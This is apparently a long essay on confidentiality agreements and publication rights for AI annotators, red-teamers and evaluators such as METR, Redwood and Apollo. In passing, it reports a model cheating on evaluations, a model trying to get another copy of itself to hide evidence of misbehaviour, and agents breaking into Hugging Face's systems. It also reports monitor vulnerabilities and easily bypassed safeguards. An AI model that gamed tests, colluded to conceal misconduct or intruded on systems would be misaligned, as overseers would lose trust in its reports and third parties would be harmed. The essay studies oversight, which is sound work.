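OpenAI's supplier terms go well beyond the table's middle column. They require written approval even for a paper that contains no secrets, dangerous detail or test questions. Accuracy is the only reason in the table that applies to such a paper, and the developer could protect accuracy by reading the draft.

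Developers have even weaker reasons to keep the contract itself secret. A developer may have a commercial interest in hiding what it pays, or in hiding a project's existence before launch, but a clause could cover those facts alone. Wording about publication rights seems unlikely to help a competitor or a terrorist, and OpenAI has already published some of its own wording.

The contractual protections that Hurel and colleagues recommend do not include a right to veto reports. Developers took part in the workshops and Google supported the work, so the omission is evidence that developers' reasons for secrecy don't support a veto. It is weak evidence, because Hurel and colleagues were writing about security and had no particular reason to consider disputes over accuracy.

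### What developers could reply

A developer could object that the table assumes secrets and safety findings are easy to separate. Suppose an evaluator concludes that a model could sabotage its developer's research, and her best evidence is that the company's monitoring system misses a certain kind of behaviour. The public needs that fact to judge the risk. But it may also be a trade secret, because it describes a proprietary system, and publishing it would show attackers where to look.

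A conclusion can reveal confidential information even without supporting details. METR asks its staff not to say, outside official communications, that no developer has a model close to doing a particular task, because outsiders could infer what METR has seen. If an evaluator announces that an unreleased model can carry out a cyberattack on its own, competitors learn that such a model exists. The developer can fairly ask the evaluator to wait or use vaguer words, but it has less reason to ask once the model is on sale.

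Redaction does not fully solve this problem. The developer can remove the detail about the monitoring system and leave the conclusion in place, but readers then have to trust the evaluator. A redaction statement shows them how much trust the report requires. For example, METR's *Frontier Risk Report* says that the companies removed nothing "important to our conclusions" except where the report notes otherwise. An outsider can also check the redactions. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted version of its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and METR (2026) discussed the public version's redactions in its review.

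A developer could also argue that a veto is safer because a virologist who misjudges which step in a protocol is dangerous can't undo the disclosure once it is published. That argument supports requiring her to submit the draft and wait while the developer marks what has to come out. It supports a veto only when removing the dangerous part would leave nothing to publish, as with a paper that consists of a jailbreak and instructions for using it.

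Finally, specialists working alone are harder to supervise than METR, which has a security lead and outside consultants. A developer that hires two hundred physicians can't easily negotiate redactions with each of them, and a blanket approval rule is easier to administer. That burden is real, but the developer can reduce it by showing most of the physicians nothing very sensitive. For example, a physician who grades answers from a public chatbot doesn't need to know when the next one will be released.

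## What can annotators and red-teamers hired as individuals say afterwards?

A physician who grades a chatbot's answers through a data vendor can usually tell people that she trains AI models, but she usually can't say whose models they are or show anyone an answer that worried her. An academic under OpenAI's researcher terms may publish results from a released model. The vendors' published rules make no such exception, so they cover the physician's work even if the model is already on sale.

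### What vendors let their experts say

Mercor's *Social Media and Internet Use Policies* set out what its contractors may post about their work. Scale AI, another large data vendor, publishes *Community Guidelines* for Outlier that also apply to Scale's other platforms. Handshake, a careers site for students and graduates that now supplies experts to AI labs, gives those experts a CV template. HumanSignal, a smaller vendor, publishes its contractor terms online. The table compares these rules on four questions an expert is likely to have.

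| Vendor | Name the client? | Describe the task? | Keep a copy of the work? | List the job on a CV? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor | No | In general terms | Not addressed, but no posting or reusing it | Yes, as contract work |
| Outlier | No | Not outside approved channels | No | Not addressed |
| Handshake | No | In general terms | Not addressed, but no sharing internal materials | Yes |
| HumanSignal | No | No project details | No | Not addressed |

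Many experts can't name the client because they don't know who it is. *You Could Be Next* (Josh Dzieza, 2026), an article for The Verge and New York magazine based on interviews with more than 30 data workers, describes projects that run under codenames, where managers call the developer only "the client". Workers who find out who it is are not allowed to tell anyone, including their colleagues. Vendors are often under the same restriction. Handshake, for example, tells universities that confidentiality agreements prevent it from naming the labs their students work for.

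Descriptions of the task have to stay vague. In Mercor's sample CV entry, the contractor wrote coding problems that models could not solve and documented the correct solutions. A cardiologist could presumably write something similar about cases of chest pain, which would reveal that some models failed, but not which models or on which cases. Dzieza quotes an even vaguer description approved in a Mercor agreement: "providing expertise in XYZ domain to improve models for a top AI lab".

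Outlier's rules are stricter. They forbid contributors to discuss projects outside approved channels and give no example of an acceptable summary. Read literally, they stop the cardiologist from telling a friend that she spent the weekend grading answers about heart failure. Scale AI seems unlikely to punish anyone for that, but a cautious person could reasonably decide to say nothing. Outlier's *Community Guidelines* (2023) contained nearly the same prohibitions three years ago, and the current version adds that contributors may not share information across Scale AI's platforms.

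Outlier also forbids contributors to print task materials, email them to themselves, save them on their own devices or keep "any records or logs" related to them outside its systems. An expert who keeps dated notes that mention her tasks may break the last of these rules. Without such notes, she would have only her memory to rely on if someone later disputed her claim that a model recommended a dangerous dose.

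The vendors are more relaxed about CVs. Mercor asks its experts to put "[Contract]" after the job title and not to list the client as their employer. In a second version of its policy, Mercor tells them to name the company as "Mercor Intelligence" and not to invent a job title. It is unclear which version is newer. The second version also allows experts to use the skills they have developed "in other parts of your life", but not to reuse the work itself. Handshake suggests the title "AI Trainer", followed by the person's field, and a description of the prompts they wrote and the outputs they checked.

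### The contracts behind the rules

HumanSignal's terms go much further than a page of advice about LinkedIn. They define confidential information as the company's and customers' materials, everything the contractor submits, and all her work product. Her submissions include "commentary, questions, feedback related to the Tasks", so if she tells a supervisor that the grading instructions are medically wrong, her complaint is confidential. HumanSignal owns the work product, which includes know-how and ideas she develops while performing the tasks.

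When the agreement ends, a contractor must return all confidential information and permanently delete any copies or "derivations". The duty of secrecy continues, and the printed terms give no end date for it. HumanSignal's *Conduct & confidentiality* page confirms that contractors may not share project details after a project ends. HumanSignal's *Confidentiality and NDA Obligations* adds that they may have to sign further agreements for particular projects, so an individual expert may have promised more than the public terms show.

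The contract's confidentiality section is also meant to benefit any third party that has entrusted information to HumanSignal, which would include the AI developer. Depending on the governing law, the developer might therefore be able to enforce the section directly against the physician, even without a contract with her. She also agrees to cover HumanSignal's losses from claims caused by her breach of the terms. If she leaked information and the developer sued HumanSignal, HumanSignal could try to recover its losses from her.

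The same section lets the contractor communicate with government agencies, and give them documents, without telling HumanSignal. It also lets her discuss pay. The public rules of Mercor, Outlier and Handshake don't mention either permission. The section also repeats the US Defend Trade Secrets Act's notice about confidential reports of suspected lawbreaking. The other vendors may have similar exceptions in the contracts that their experts sign.

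Mercor asks experts to sign an offer letter, a worker agreement, a Confidential Information and Inventions Assignment Agreement, and a tax form. They can read each document before signing it and download it after the contract ends. Mercor says the agreement is the same for all contractors "to ensure fairness and consistency" and that the company won't remove or amend individual sections. Experts who find a clause unfair can write to the support desk, which may pass their question to the legal department.

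Workers may have little time to read the contract before signing it. Dzieza describes a former journalist he calls Katya, who received an offer from Mercor at 6:30 on a Sunday evening after her previous project had suddenly ended. The email told her to sign the contract and join an onboarding call 45 minutes later, and she accepted.

Dzieza also reports that workers had filed three class actions against Mercor in the six months before his March 2026 article, and that others had sued Surge AI and Scale AI. The suits allege that the companies misclassify workers as independent contractors. As he describes them, the suits don't challenge the NDAs, but a ruling that the workers are employees could change what secrecy the companies may lawfully demand, because employees often have rights that contractors lack.

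### What physicians say in public

Some physicians write about this work at length. Mozibox's *My Experience Working with Mercor Intelligence Training AI Models*, a post on a website for doctors, describes an unnamed physician's first project. The physician invented clinical cases to test a model, starting with one in occupational medicine, and a reviewer commented on them. The doctors on the project shared a Slack channel, which the physician found friendly and intellectually engaging.

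According to the post, Mercor's contract also defines "Developed IP" broadly enough to give the company a claim to anything connected with the work, even if the physician made it in her own time with her own tools. The exception for unrelated work is narrow. A cardiologist who is writing a textbook chapter on difficult cases or building a teaching app would therefore want to read that definition before she starts work for Mercor.

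Mozibox's *AI as a Toy or a Tool?*, written after a third Mercor project, describes the review process. A second physician checks each task, then a senior reviewer checks it again, and then it goes through another layer of quality control. Mercor expected at least ten hours a week and a reply to feedback within a day. The author, by then a reviewer, was surprised that models could handle very complex prompts but then fail on simple ones, and concluded that AI had so far been largely "a toy" in high-stakes settings.

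Neither post identifies the developer or the model, and neither gives an example of a prompt the model failed or says how often it failed. A hospital deciding whether to buy a medical chatbot could learn from them that one experienced evaluator doesn't yet trust AI with clinical decisions. It couldn't learn whether the chatbot it was considering was among those she had tested. (The posts don't say how much of this the author left out because of the contract. She may simply have been writing for doctors who wanted to know what the job was like.)

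The testimonials on Mercor's *Healthcare & Clinical Experts* page are less informative. One is from an "Internal Medicine Physician" and another is from a "Hematology / Oncology Reviewer" who mentions identifying "reasoning failures" in complex cases. Mercor selected them to recruit more physicians, so they are poor evidence of what its experts would say if they spoke freely.

Academics sometimes list such work under their own names. Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Handshake AI Fellowship* page records that Nathan C. Walker did paid evaluations of model outputs for Handshake, and that the university's conflict-of-interest office reviewed the arrangement and found no conflict with his research. The page does not name any lab whose models he evaluated. That omission matters more for an AI ethics researcher than for most people, because readers might want to know whether he had worked for a company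 he writes about.

These few accounts come from people who chose to write or whom a vendor chose to quote. Nobody appears to have surveyed physicians or scientists about what they learned in this work but didn't publish.

### What interviews with data workers add

The best-known interviews about NDAs in AI data work come from Equidem, a human rights organisation that studied data labellers and content moderators in Africa, Asia and South America. Shivakumar and Silliman Bhattacharjee (2025) describe the results in an opinion piece, *How NDAs Became the AI Industry's Tool for Surveillance and Silence*. Silliman Bhattacharjee is Equidem's head of research, and Shivakumar is a consultant for the organisation.

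They quote Onyango, a young Kenyan data labeller whose work was subcontracted from Meta and OpenAI, as saying, "I cannot share anything with my family." He said he had kept everything bottled up because he had signed an NDA. They say such agreements also stop workers from talking to therapists. Their wider study recorded more than 60 cases of serious psychological harm, including depression and post-traumatic stress, among people who often had to look at images of murder, rape and child abuse.

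Many of the workers Equidem approached wouldn't talk. In Colombia, 75 of 105 (71 per cent) declined, and in Kenya, 68 of 110 (62 per cent) did. Local organisers and union leaders blamed the NDAs. They know the workers well, but they were explaining other people's refusals. Some workers might have refused to discuss their employer with a human rights group even without an NDA, so the figures don't show how many refusals the NDAs caused.

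Most of these workers are not credentialed specialists and can't take the same risks as a cardiologist, for example. Mercor advertises $130 to $180 an hour for specialists in internal medicine, emergency medicine and cardiology. A physician with a practice can give up that income if she dislikes the contract. She is also more likely to know a lawyer, and to realise that an NDA doesn't necessarily prevent her from contacting a regulator. By contrast, Equidem's interviewees were unsure what they could say even to their own families.

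The material is usually different too. Handshake tells universities that it takes no projects involving violent or sexually explicit content. Onyango's silence mainly harmed Onyango, but when a physician can't discuss a wrong answer about insulin, it mainly harms other doctors and patients who might have used the information.

But credentials don't guarantee bargaining power. Dzieza interviewed lawyers, screenwriters and people with advanced degrees who depended on this work after losing other jobs. Mercor ended one project that paid $21 an hour and invited the same workers to do the same job for $16, and thousands did. Like the workers Equidem met, specialists with no other income work through intermediaries, under broad bans on sharing project information, and can lose their income without warning.

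### Prohibition and self-censorship

Some of this silence goes beyond what the contracts require. Mercor expressly allows its experts to discuss how it recruits them and manages projects, and to review it on Glassdoor, Trustpilot and Google. Yet most of the workers who told Dzieza about those subjects asked him to use pseudonyms because they feared retaliation. On public forums, some workers replace a project's codename with one of their own, so "Raven" might become "Poe".

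Their caution makes sense. A Mercor spokesperson told Dzieza that its projects can "extend, pause, or end at any time". On Data Annotation Tech, the platform through which Surge AI hires, workers may find their task list empty, and the company doesn't tell them that it has dismissed them or why. If a worker posted a complaint the week before, neither she nor her colleagues can know whether that was the reason, and some colleagues will decide not to post. The company can frighten people this way without enforcing an NDA or even intending to.

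Some complaints are missing because a company deleted them, not because workers censored themselves. When Mercor workers posted about the pay cut on the company's own Reddit forum, its representatives quickly deleted the posts. Workers then opened two forums that the company didn't control, where they were much blunter.

Onyango's case is harder to classify. Telling a spouse that work was upsetting reveals nothing about the project, and a court would be unlikely to punish him for it. But describing the images that upset him could break a rule like Outlier's, which forbids sharing project information with "any third-party" and makes no exception for relatives or therapists. He may have understood the ban on details correctly but been more careful than necessary about sharing his feelings.

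Being unable to discuss past work also affects pay. Matthew McMullen, an executive who has worked in the data industry since the mid-2010s, told Dzieza that this gives the labs "pricing power", because people who can't prove what they have done can't demand what they are worth. Mercor and Handshake partly address this by allowing CV entries, and Mercor also issues a letter confirming that the expert took part in a project. A future client can check the letter but still can't tell whether the expert's work was good.

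Nobody appears to have compared what experts' contracts forbid with what the experts believe they forbid. Dzieza's interviews show that some professionals are afraid to speak. But he was reporting on working conditions and didn't choose a representative sample, so the interviews can't show how common the fear is among physicians with secure jobs elsewhere.

### Nathan Labenz and GPT-4, 2022

Red-teamers who deal directly with a developer know whose model they are testing, so they have more to disclose. In three older disputes, all involving OpenAI, outside contributors objected to how a project treated them or the public.

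In the autumn of 2022 Nathan Labenz, an entrepreneur whose company was an OpenAI customer, tested GPT-4 before its release. He described the experience on X and on his podcast, *The Cognitive Revolution*, in November 2023, shortly after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, its chief executive. He said he spent about two months testing, first with a version that had no safety training and then with a supposedly safer one whose safeguards he found easy to get around.

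He thought the testing was inadequate for such a capable model. After consulting a few people he trusted, he approached a member of OpenAI's board, who had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 but had not tried it. OpenAI then removed him from the testing programme, and the board member told him of a complaint that he had been indiscreet. This is his account, and it doesn't establish whether OpenAI objected to his contacting the board member, his earlier conversations, or both.

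OpenAI penalised him without going to court, by ending his access. By the time he told the public, GPT-4 had been on sale for eight months. Under the supplier terms OpenAI has since published, telling a director might not count as disclosure, since a director is part of the company. Talking to outside friends would count, and so would a podcast about a version OpenAI never released. The published excerpts don't give testers a way to take concerns to the board.

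### The Sora artists, 2024

On 26 November 2024, a group of artists with early access to Sora, OpenAI's video generator, put a tool on Hugging Face that let anyone use Sora. OpenAI shut off access within hours. In an open letter, the group complained that hundreds of artists were testing the product without pay for a company worth $150 billion. They also objected that OpenAI had to approve every output before an artist could share it. They said they weren't against artists using AI, but that the programme was more for publicity than for criticism.

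OpenAI answered that participation was voluntary and that nobody had to give feedback. It told reporters that the artists' only obligations were to use Sora responsibly and not to share confidential details during development. That sounds milder than a rule requiring approval for every output, but the two accounts are compatible if OpenAI treated each unreleased video as confidential. OpenAI didn't explain what it considered confidential.

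The protesters let strangers use an unreleased model and published a letter about unpaid work and publicity, two acts that a contract would normally treat separately. Sharing access breaks almost any reasonable secrecy agreement, and most reasons for secrecy would support banning it. A letter like theirs reveals little that a competitor could use. According to the letter, an artist who had only wanted to show a bad video and criticise it would still have needed OpenAI's permission.

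OpenAI released Sora to paying subscribers that December, and any of them could then make a video and criticise it publicly. The approval rule the artists described no longer applied to the released product, but OpenAI's supplier terms from a year later contain a similar requirement.

### The FrontierMath problem writers, 2024 and 2025

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult, unpublished mathematics problems for testing AI models. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, announced it in November 2024, after recruiting more than 60 mathematicians to help write it. According to a January 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, contributors had signed NDAs and agreed not to discuss the problems by email, to keep the questions out of training data. Many of them didn't know that OpenAI was paying for the project.

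Epoch disclosed the funding around 20 December 2024, when OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about a quarter of the problems. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, later wrote that the contract had barred Epoch from revealing the funding or OpenAI's access to most of the data until around that launch. He acknowledged that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. He also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems.

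In a fuller explanation that January, Epoch said that OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and could see the solutions to all but 50, which Epoch was holding back. Carina Hong, then a doctoral student at Stanford, reported that six contributors had told her they didn't know OpenAI would have access that its competitors lacked. Most said they weren't sure they would have taken part if they had known.

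The secrecy clause in the contract between OpenAI and Epoch hid OpenAI's role from the mathematicians while they were carefully keeping the problems secret. Knowing about that role might have changed their decision to join. Their own NDAs were not the cause, because they couldn't have revealed something nobody had told them.

Epoch has since disclosed OpenAI's funding, ownership and access, so a mathematician can now look these up before contributing. Data vendors still routinely withhold the same facts. Handshake lets its experts decline individual projects, but a biologist can't reliably avoid helping a particular developer if she doesn't know which developer she is working for.

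## What have evaluation organisations been allowed to publish?

An organisation with lawyers and a reputation can negotiate its contract, while a physician who works through a data vendor can only accept or refuse. METR has negotiated with several developers since 2023, and it usually tells readers who could review, redact or block a report, so outsiders can follow the results. Over that time developers have shown METR far more of their internal work. Its right to publish has grown less steadily, and in 2026 the terms changed from one project to the next, sometimes for the worse.

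### METR's terms from 2023 to 2026

The table covers METR's best-documented projects with developers, in rough order of date.

| Date | Developer and subject | What METR could see | What the developer controlled | Could METR disclose redactions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | OpenAI and Anthropic: GPT-4 and Claude | Early versions of GPT-4, but not the final one | Everything, under an NDA | No, and it had no right to disclose findings either |
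| August 2025 | OpenAI: GPT-5 | The model's reasoning and OpenAI's answers to a checklist | Approval by communications and legal staff | A METR employee later listed them on a forum |
| October 2025 to November 2026 | Anthropic: five reviews of its own risk reports | The reports and some non-public material | What to leave out of its own reports | Yes, in the March 2026 review |
| November 2025 | OpenAI: GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | The model's reasoning and confidential assurances | Approval by communications and legal staff | METR marked one assurance as confidential |
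| May 2026 (work in February and March) | Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI: AI agents used internally | The most capable internal models and information about their use | Redaction and a silent exit, but no approval right | Yes, if METR thought them highly relevant |
| June 2026 | OpenAI: GPT-5.6 Sol | The final model, its raw reasoning and internal incidents | Approval by communications and legal staff | METR said the review changed no conclusions |
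| August 2026 | OpenAI: the Hugging Face attack | More than a thousand transcripts, over six days on site | Redaction of any non-public information except the outline of the terms | Yes, in a redaction statement |
| October 2026 (work in July and August) | OpenAI: monitoring of its agents, with Redwood Research | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | Redaction, and publication of a broad summary only | No |
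| October 2026 | Anthropic: how far AI speeds up its research | Employee-like access | Redaction of any non-public information | Yes, and whether the findings depended on them |

METR tested GPT-4 and Claude while it was still a team inside another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center. METR has since written that nobody should think it "audited" either model. It had neither the right nor the duty to tell anyone outside OpenAI and Anthropic what it had found, and no one formally expected its results to affect the decision to release. OpenAI disclosed in its GPT-4 system card that the team had not tested the final version and could not fine-tune the model (train it further for particular tasks).

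### Reports that OpenAI had to approve

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, asked OpenAI what outside testers may publish. According to OpenAI's answers in the institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), anyone who tests a released model independently may publish without asking the company. Results from red-teaming before release fall under an NDA or need prior approval, and OpenAI has the final say over what goes into a system card.

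METR's report on GPT-5, in August 2025, needed that approval. On the forum LessWrong, METR's Lucas Sato later listed what had come out of it:

- some details and wording of an "assurance checklist" that OpenAI had answered;
- some longer extracts from the model's reasoning;
- background on an interim report that METR had sent to OpenAI on 1 August.

He said that none of the cuts affected METR's conclusions or tone. But the checklist was important to the evaluation. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. Readers could tell that METR had relied on OpenAI's word, but they could not read everything OpenAI had said.

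The report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, three months later, has a similar gap. METR listed five assumptions behind its risk assessment and summarised what OpenAI had told it in support of each. It assumed OpenAI's statements were true without verifying them. For one assumption, METR wrote only that OpenAI had shared confidential information.

METR estimated that the model had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours and 42 minutes. On an aggressive projection, OpenAI's models would manage tasks of about 13 hours by April 2026. METR thought a model would need to manage tasks of at least 20 hours to cause the catastrophes it was studying, so it judged the risk to be low. Readers can follow this calculation, but they can't see what OpenAI said about the assumptions behind it.

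The June 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol repeats METR's note about OpenAI's approval word for word. Yet OpenAI approved some embarrassing findings. METR reported that it had caught Sol cheating on its tests more often than any public model it had run with the same software. OpenAI had also told METR about internal incidents, including attempts by the model to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR's estimate of the length of task Sol could manage ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how it scored the cheating, and it didn't consider any of the figures reliable.

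So OpenAI did not use its veto to keep bad news about Sol from the public. Outsiders can infer little from this about how often it has used the veto elsewhere, because a blocked conclusion never appears in print and an NDA might prevent METR from disclosing the block. METR told readers not to treat the Sol evaluation as robust formal oversight, and not to rely on METR to hold OpenAI to account.

METR does not always need a developer's permission to publish. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports since March 2023 and marks 12 of them as partnerships with a developer, including all those on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The other three cover Chinese models, from DeepSeek and the Qwen family, that anyone can download. METR could test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models after release and publish what it liked, but it would not see the raw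 reasoning and internal incidents that made the Sol report informative.

### Reviews of Anthropic's own risk reports

METR has also reviewed risk reports that Anthropic wrote about itself. METR's list of posts, *Updates*, includes five such reviews between October 2025 and November 2026. In the October 2025 review, METR warned that its methods would not hold up against a developer that tried to game them.

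In February 2026, Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and later revised it. METR reviewed both versions and described in an appendix how its two reviews differed.

The review of May 2026 was much more critical. METR (2026) did not think Anthropic's report on the risk of AI automating its own research adequately supported its conclusion. Part of the evidence was a survey about the use of Anthropic's models, and METR objected to the survey's sample size and to the framing and coarseness of its questions. METR added that its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys.

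Anthropic evidently tolerated harsh public criticism, but it may still have had the power to stop the review and chosen not to use it.

The same review shows a weakness in disclosing redactions. Anthropic's case relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and the survey, but the public saw only summaries of them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* states that Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any specific redactions, and that METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave out the underlying evidence. If a company summarises its evidence instead of redacting it, an evaluator can truthfully report no redactions even though readers can't check the evidence.

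### The Frontier Risk Report and the silent exit

The companies had no veto over METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, and METR called this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. METR sent them a draft of the public report a week before publication to notify them, not to seek their approval. It made small edits for accuracy and added some information in response to their comments.

Until a company agreed to the release of any non-public information, it could leave the project without METR telling anyone, which METR calls the option to "exit silently". A company could therefore have dropped out because it disliked METR's private report on it. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI stayed, but readers cannot tell whether another company started and left. This matters if they use the published report to judge the industry, because a company with something to hide has the most reason to leave.

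METR needed to persuade four competitors to try an untested process, and letting them withdraw silently made it less risky for them to start. METR accepts that this weakened accountability. It wrote that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability, and that any company could have withdrawn partway through for any reason.

The companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR decided which cuts were important enough to mention in its redaction statement, and it calls that a subjective judgement. It also discloses that the companies removed "a number of interesting pieces of color" that supported its main claims, and that the text doesn't mark those cuts. A reader who trusts METR can therefore rely on its conclusions, but can't tell how much supporting evidence the companies removed.

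### Two projects at OpenAI in one summer

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI invited two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, to study how the agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of the study as well as its findings.

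OpenAI first planned a two-day visit, from 29 to 31 July. It invited the investigators back twice in August, the second time to give them a fuller set of transcripts after they complained of gaps. It also chose the period they would study, 26 June to 13 July. Earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies were out of scope. The investigators did not see OpenAI's separate report on the attack before publication and could not confirm it.

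OpenAI agreed from the start that the investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work in general, but it could redact any other non-public information. Their private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 extracts from the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to thirty, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others in curly brackets. They also noted where OpenAI had removed figures or part of an agent's name.

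These marks are more useful than a general statement at the top because they show which sentences are an agent's own words and where a number is missing. The investigators negotiated with OpenAI over how to describe each redaction. In their redaction statement, they address any cuts for which the two sides could not agree on a description, and say that none of these was important to the conclusions.

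OpenAI commented on more than confidential information, and in response Wijk and colleagues corrected errors and changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. Readers have only the final version, so they can't tell whether the August changes made the report fairer or merely gentler. OpenAI had more formal power over the GPT-5.6 Sol report, which it had the right to block, but METR says it made no changes to that report's tone after OpenAI reviewed it.

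METR and Redwood were doing another project at OpenAI at the same time, on different terms. Between 21 July and 11 August, one researcher from each organisation tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. CNA reports that the researchers had staff with them on site and worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report. METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary, which OpenAI could redact, and they could not independently disclose what it had redacted.

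According to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*, which relays a CNBC report, the two organisations said they had not intended the pilot to give the public a full view of the monitoring system. That is a good reason to keep the 61 pages private, but it doesn't explain why METR and Redwood could not disclose redactions. If they had told readers that OpenAI had cut something important from the summary, an attacker would have learned nothing about where to look.

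The monitoring test and the Hugging Face investigation overlapped for about two weeks and involved the same developer and the same two nonprofits, so neither METR's experience nor OpenAI's general attitude to outsiders easily explains the different terms. OpenAI may have thought its monitoring system was more sensitive than the transcripts. It also had a stronger motive to allow a credible public report on the attack, because the attack had harmed another company and was already public knowledge, while nobody outside was waiting for the results of the monitoring test.

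### Apollo Research's terms at OpenAI

OpenAI announced its four embedded assessors in November 2026 and said they could publish their findings after it redacted confidential information. Apollo Research, one of the four, has explained its terms in more detail, and the blogger thezvi quotes them in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

Apollo plans to publish two reports. One will cover whether training encourages models to work covertly against their developer, and the other will cover OpenAI's tests, its internal use of the models and whether anyone would detect such behaviour. Apollo will also list the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and limit readers' ability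 to judge them.

A separate rule covers what OpenAI staff say in conversation. Apollo can publish a staff member's claim only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer told an Apollo researcher that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo would need either OpenAI's confirmation or independent evidence such as logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm a claim, Apollo may say that it declined and explain how this limits the conclusions. The rule prevents Apollo from publishing rumours as fact, but it also lets OpenAI keep an employee's true statement out of the report when Apollo can find no other proof.

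A developer can also limit a report by restricting what the evaluator sees. According to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026), Apollo's access covers only the models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI. OpenAI may withhold material because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but it has promised not to withhold data merely because they are unfavourable. Apollo could struggle to detect a breach, since OpenAI could usually give one of the permitted reasons.

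The other assessors have different terms. According to thezvi, Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will write mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though ITPro reports that it will also publish some of its findings.

An evaluator can also refuse to take part. *Scheming research*, Apollo Research's list of its assessments, records that Apollo declined to provide any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo published this refusal, but the public would not have known if a company had left METR's pilot.

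### Dependence on future access

To avoid depending on developers for money, METR refuses payment for its assessments and tells donors that it can't take gifts from employees of frontier AI companies. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Wijk and colleagues estimate that the free model use they accepted for the Hugging Face investigation was worth about $400,000.

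METR still needs access, though, and a developer that didn't like the previous report can refuse it without giving a reason. METR has been candid about the effects. It says its need for good working relationships influenced the *Frontier Risk Report* in several ways:

- it offered companies the silent exit;
- it set a relatively high bar for objecting to their redactions;
- it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment;
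- it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

Careful writers often leave out weak or marginal claims about any subject. METR's footnote mentions only unflattering claims, so it is unclear whether METR applied the same test to flattering ones. If it cut doubtful criticism but kept doubtful praise, the report would be more favourable than the evidence supports, even if every sentence in it were true.

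Wijk and colleagues had a different worry about the Hugging Face report, which was that a harsh account might discourage other developers from bringing in outsiders after a serious incident. They say this affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They were concerned about future investigations by anyone, not just METR's own access, but they still shaped the report partly to keep companies willing to allow such investigations. In both reports METR says that it stands by its conclusions.

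Redwood also has reason to stay on good terms with developers. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Redwood Research's reviewer mostly agrees with the analysis in an OpenAI safety post and invites staff at frontier companies to get in touch if they would like similar reviews. The analysis may fully deserve his agreement, but he was writing partly for the people who decide whether he can do more of these reviews.

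Outsiders can't measure how much any of this changes a report, because they can't compare the public reports with the confidential ones.

### Whom does this kind of evaluation serve?

Critics argue that evaluation on these terms mainly serves the companies. One reader commented on METR's summary of the *Frontier Risk Report* that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. The companies also learn more than the public. OpenAI got 61 pages on its monitoring system while the public got a summary, and the private report on the Hugging Face attack had more than three times as many raw extracts as the public version.

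The companies also gain politically. According to ITPro, OpenAI presented its embedded assessments as support for its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement in which it had promised independent assessments of its safety controls.

Some of the harshest criticism came from three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been its technical contact for the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. Boise State Public Radio quotes his view that embedded auditing works only if auditors really get employee-level access and are not "hired to do a specific job". Another, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access that he thought the company had already promised publicly. The researchers know how OpenAI deals with evaluators, but their accounts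 need corroboration because they have a grievance against the company. The published terms do confirm that the assessors have narrower access than employees.

A confidential report can still make users safer if it leads the developer to repair a flaw. Secrecy does more harm when the report assesses whether the developer keeps its promises, because a company has little reason to publicise its own failures. Thezvi welcomes the November programme as a start but objects that none of the four organisations will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

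The evaluators reply that both access and editorial freedom have grown. According to Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown*, METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said greater access had made the GPT-5 evaluation more meaningful than those of earlier models. METR said the *Frontier Risk Report* involved more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than its earlier projects. It also called the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation an "excellent step forward" and said it was glad to try out methods without the friction of formal oversight.

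The record supports the claim about access. In 2023 METR couldn't test the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released. By 2025 it could read a model's reasoning, and in 2026 it read source code, worked on developers' premises and studied models that companies were using only internally.

Editorial freedom has not grown in the same way. METR has much more of it than in 2023, but its terms did not improve steadily during 2026. METR had no right to publish in 2023 and needed OpenAI's approval in 2025. In May 2026 it published a report that no company could veto, but a month later it needed OpenAI's approval again. It could tell readers about redactions in the August report and in its October assessment of Anthropic, but not in the October monitoring report.

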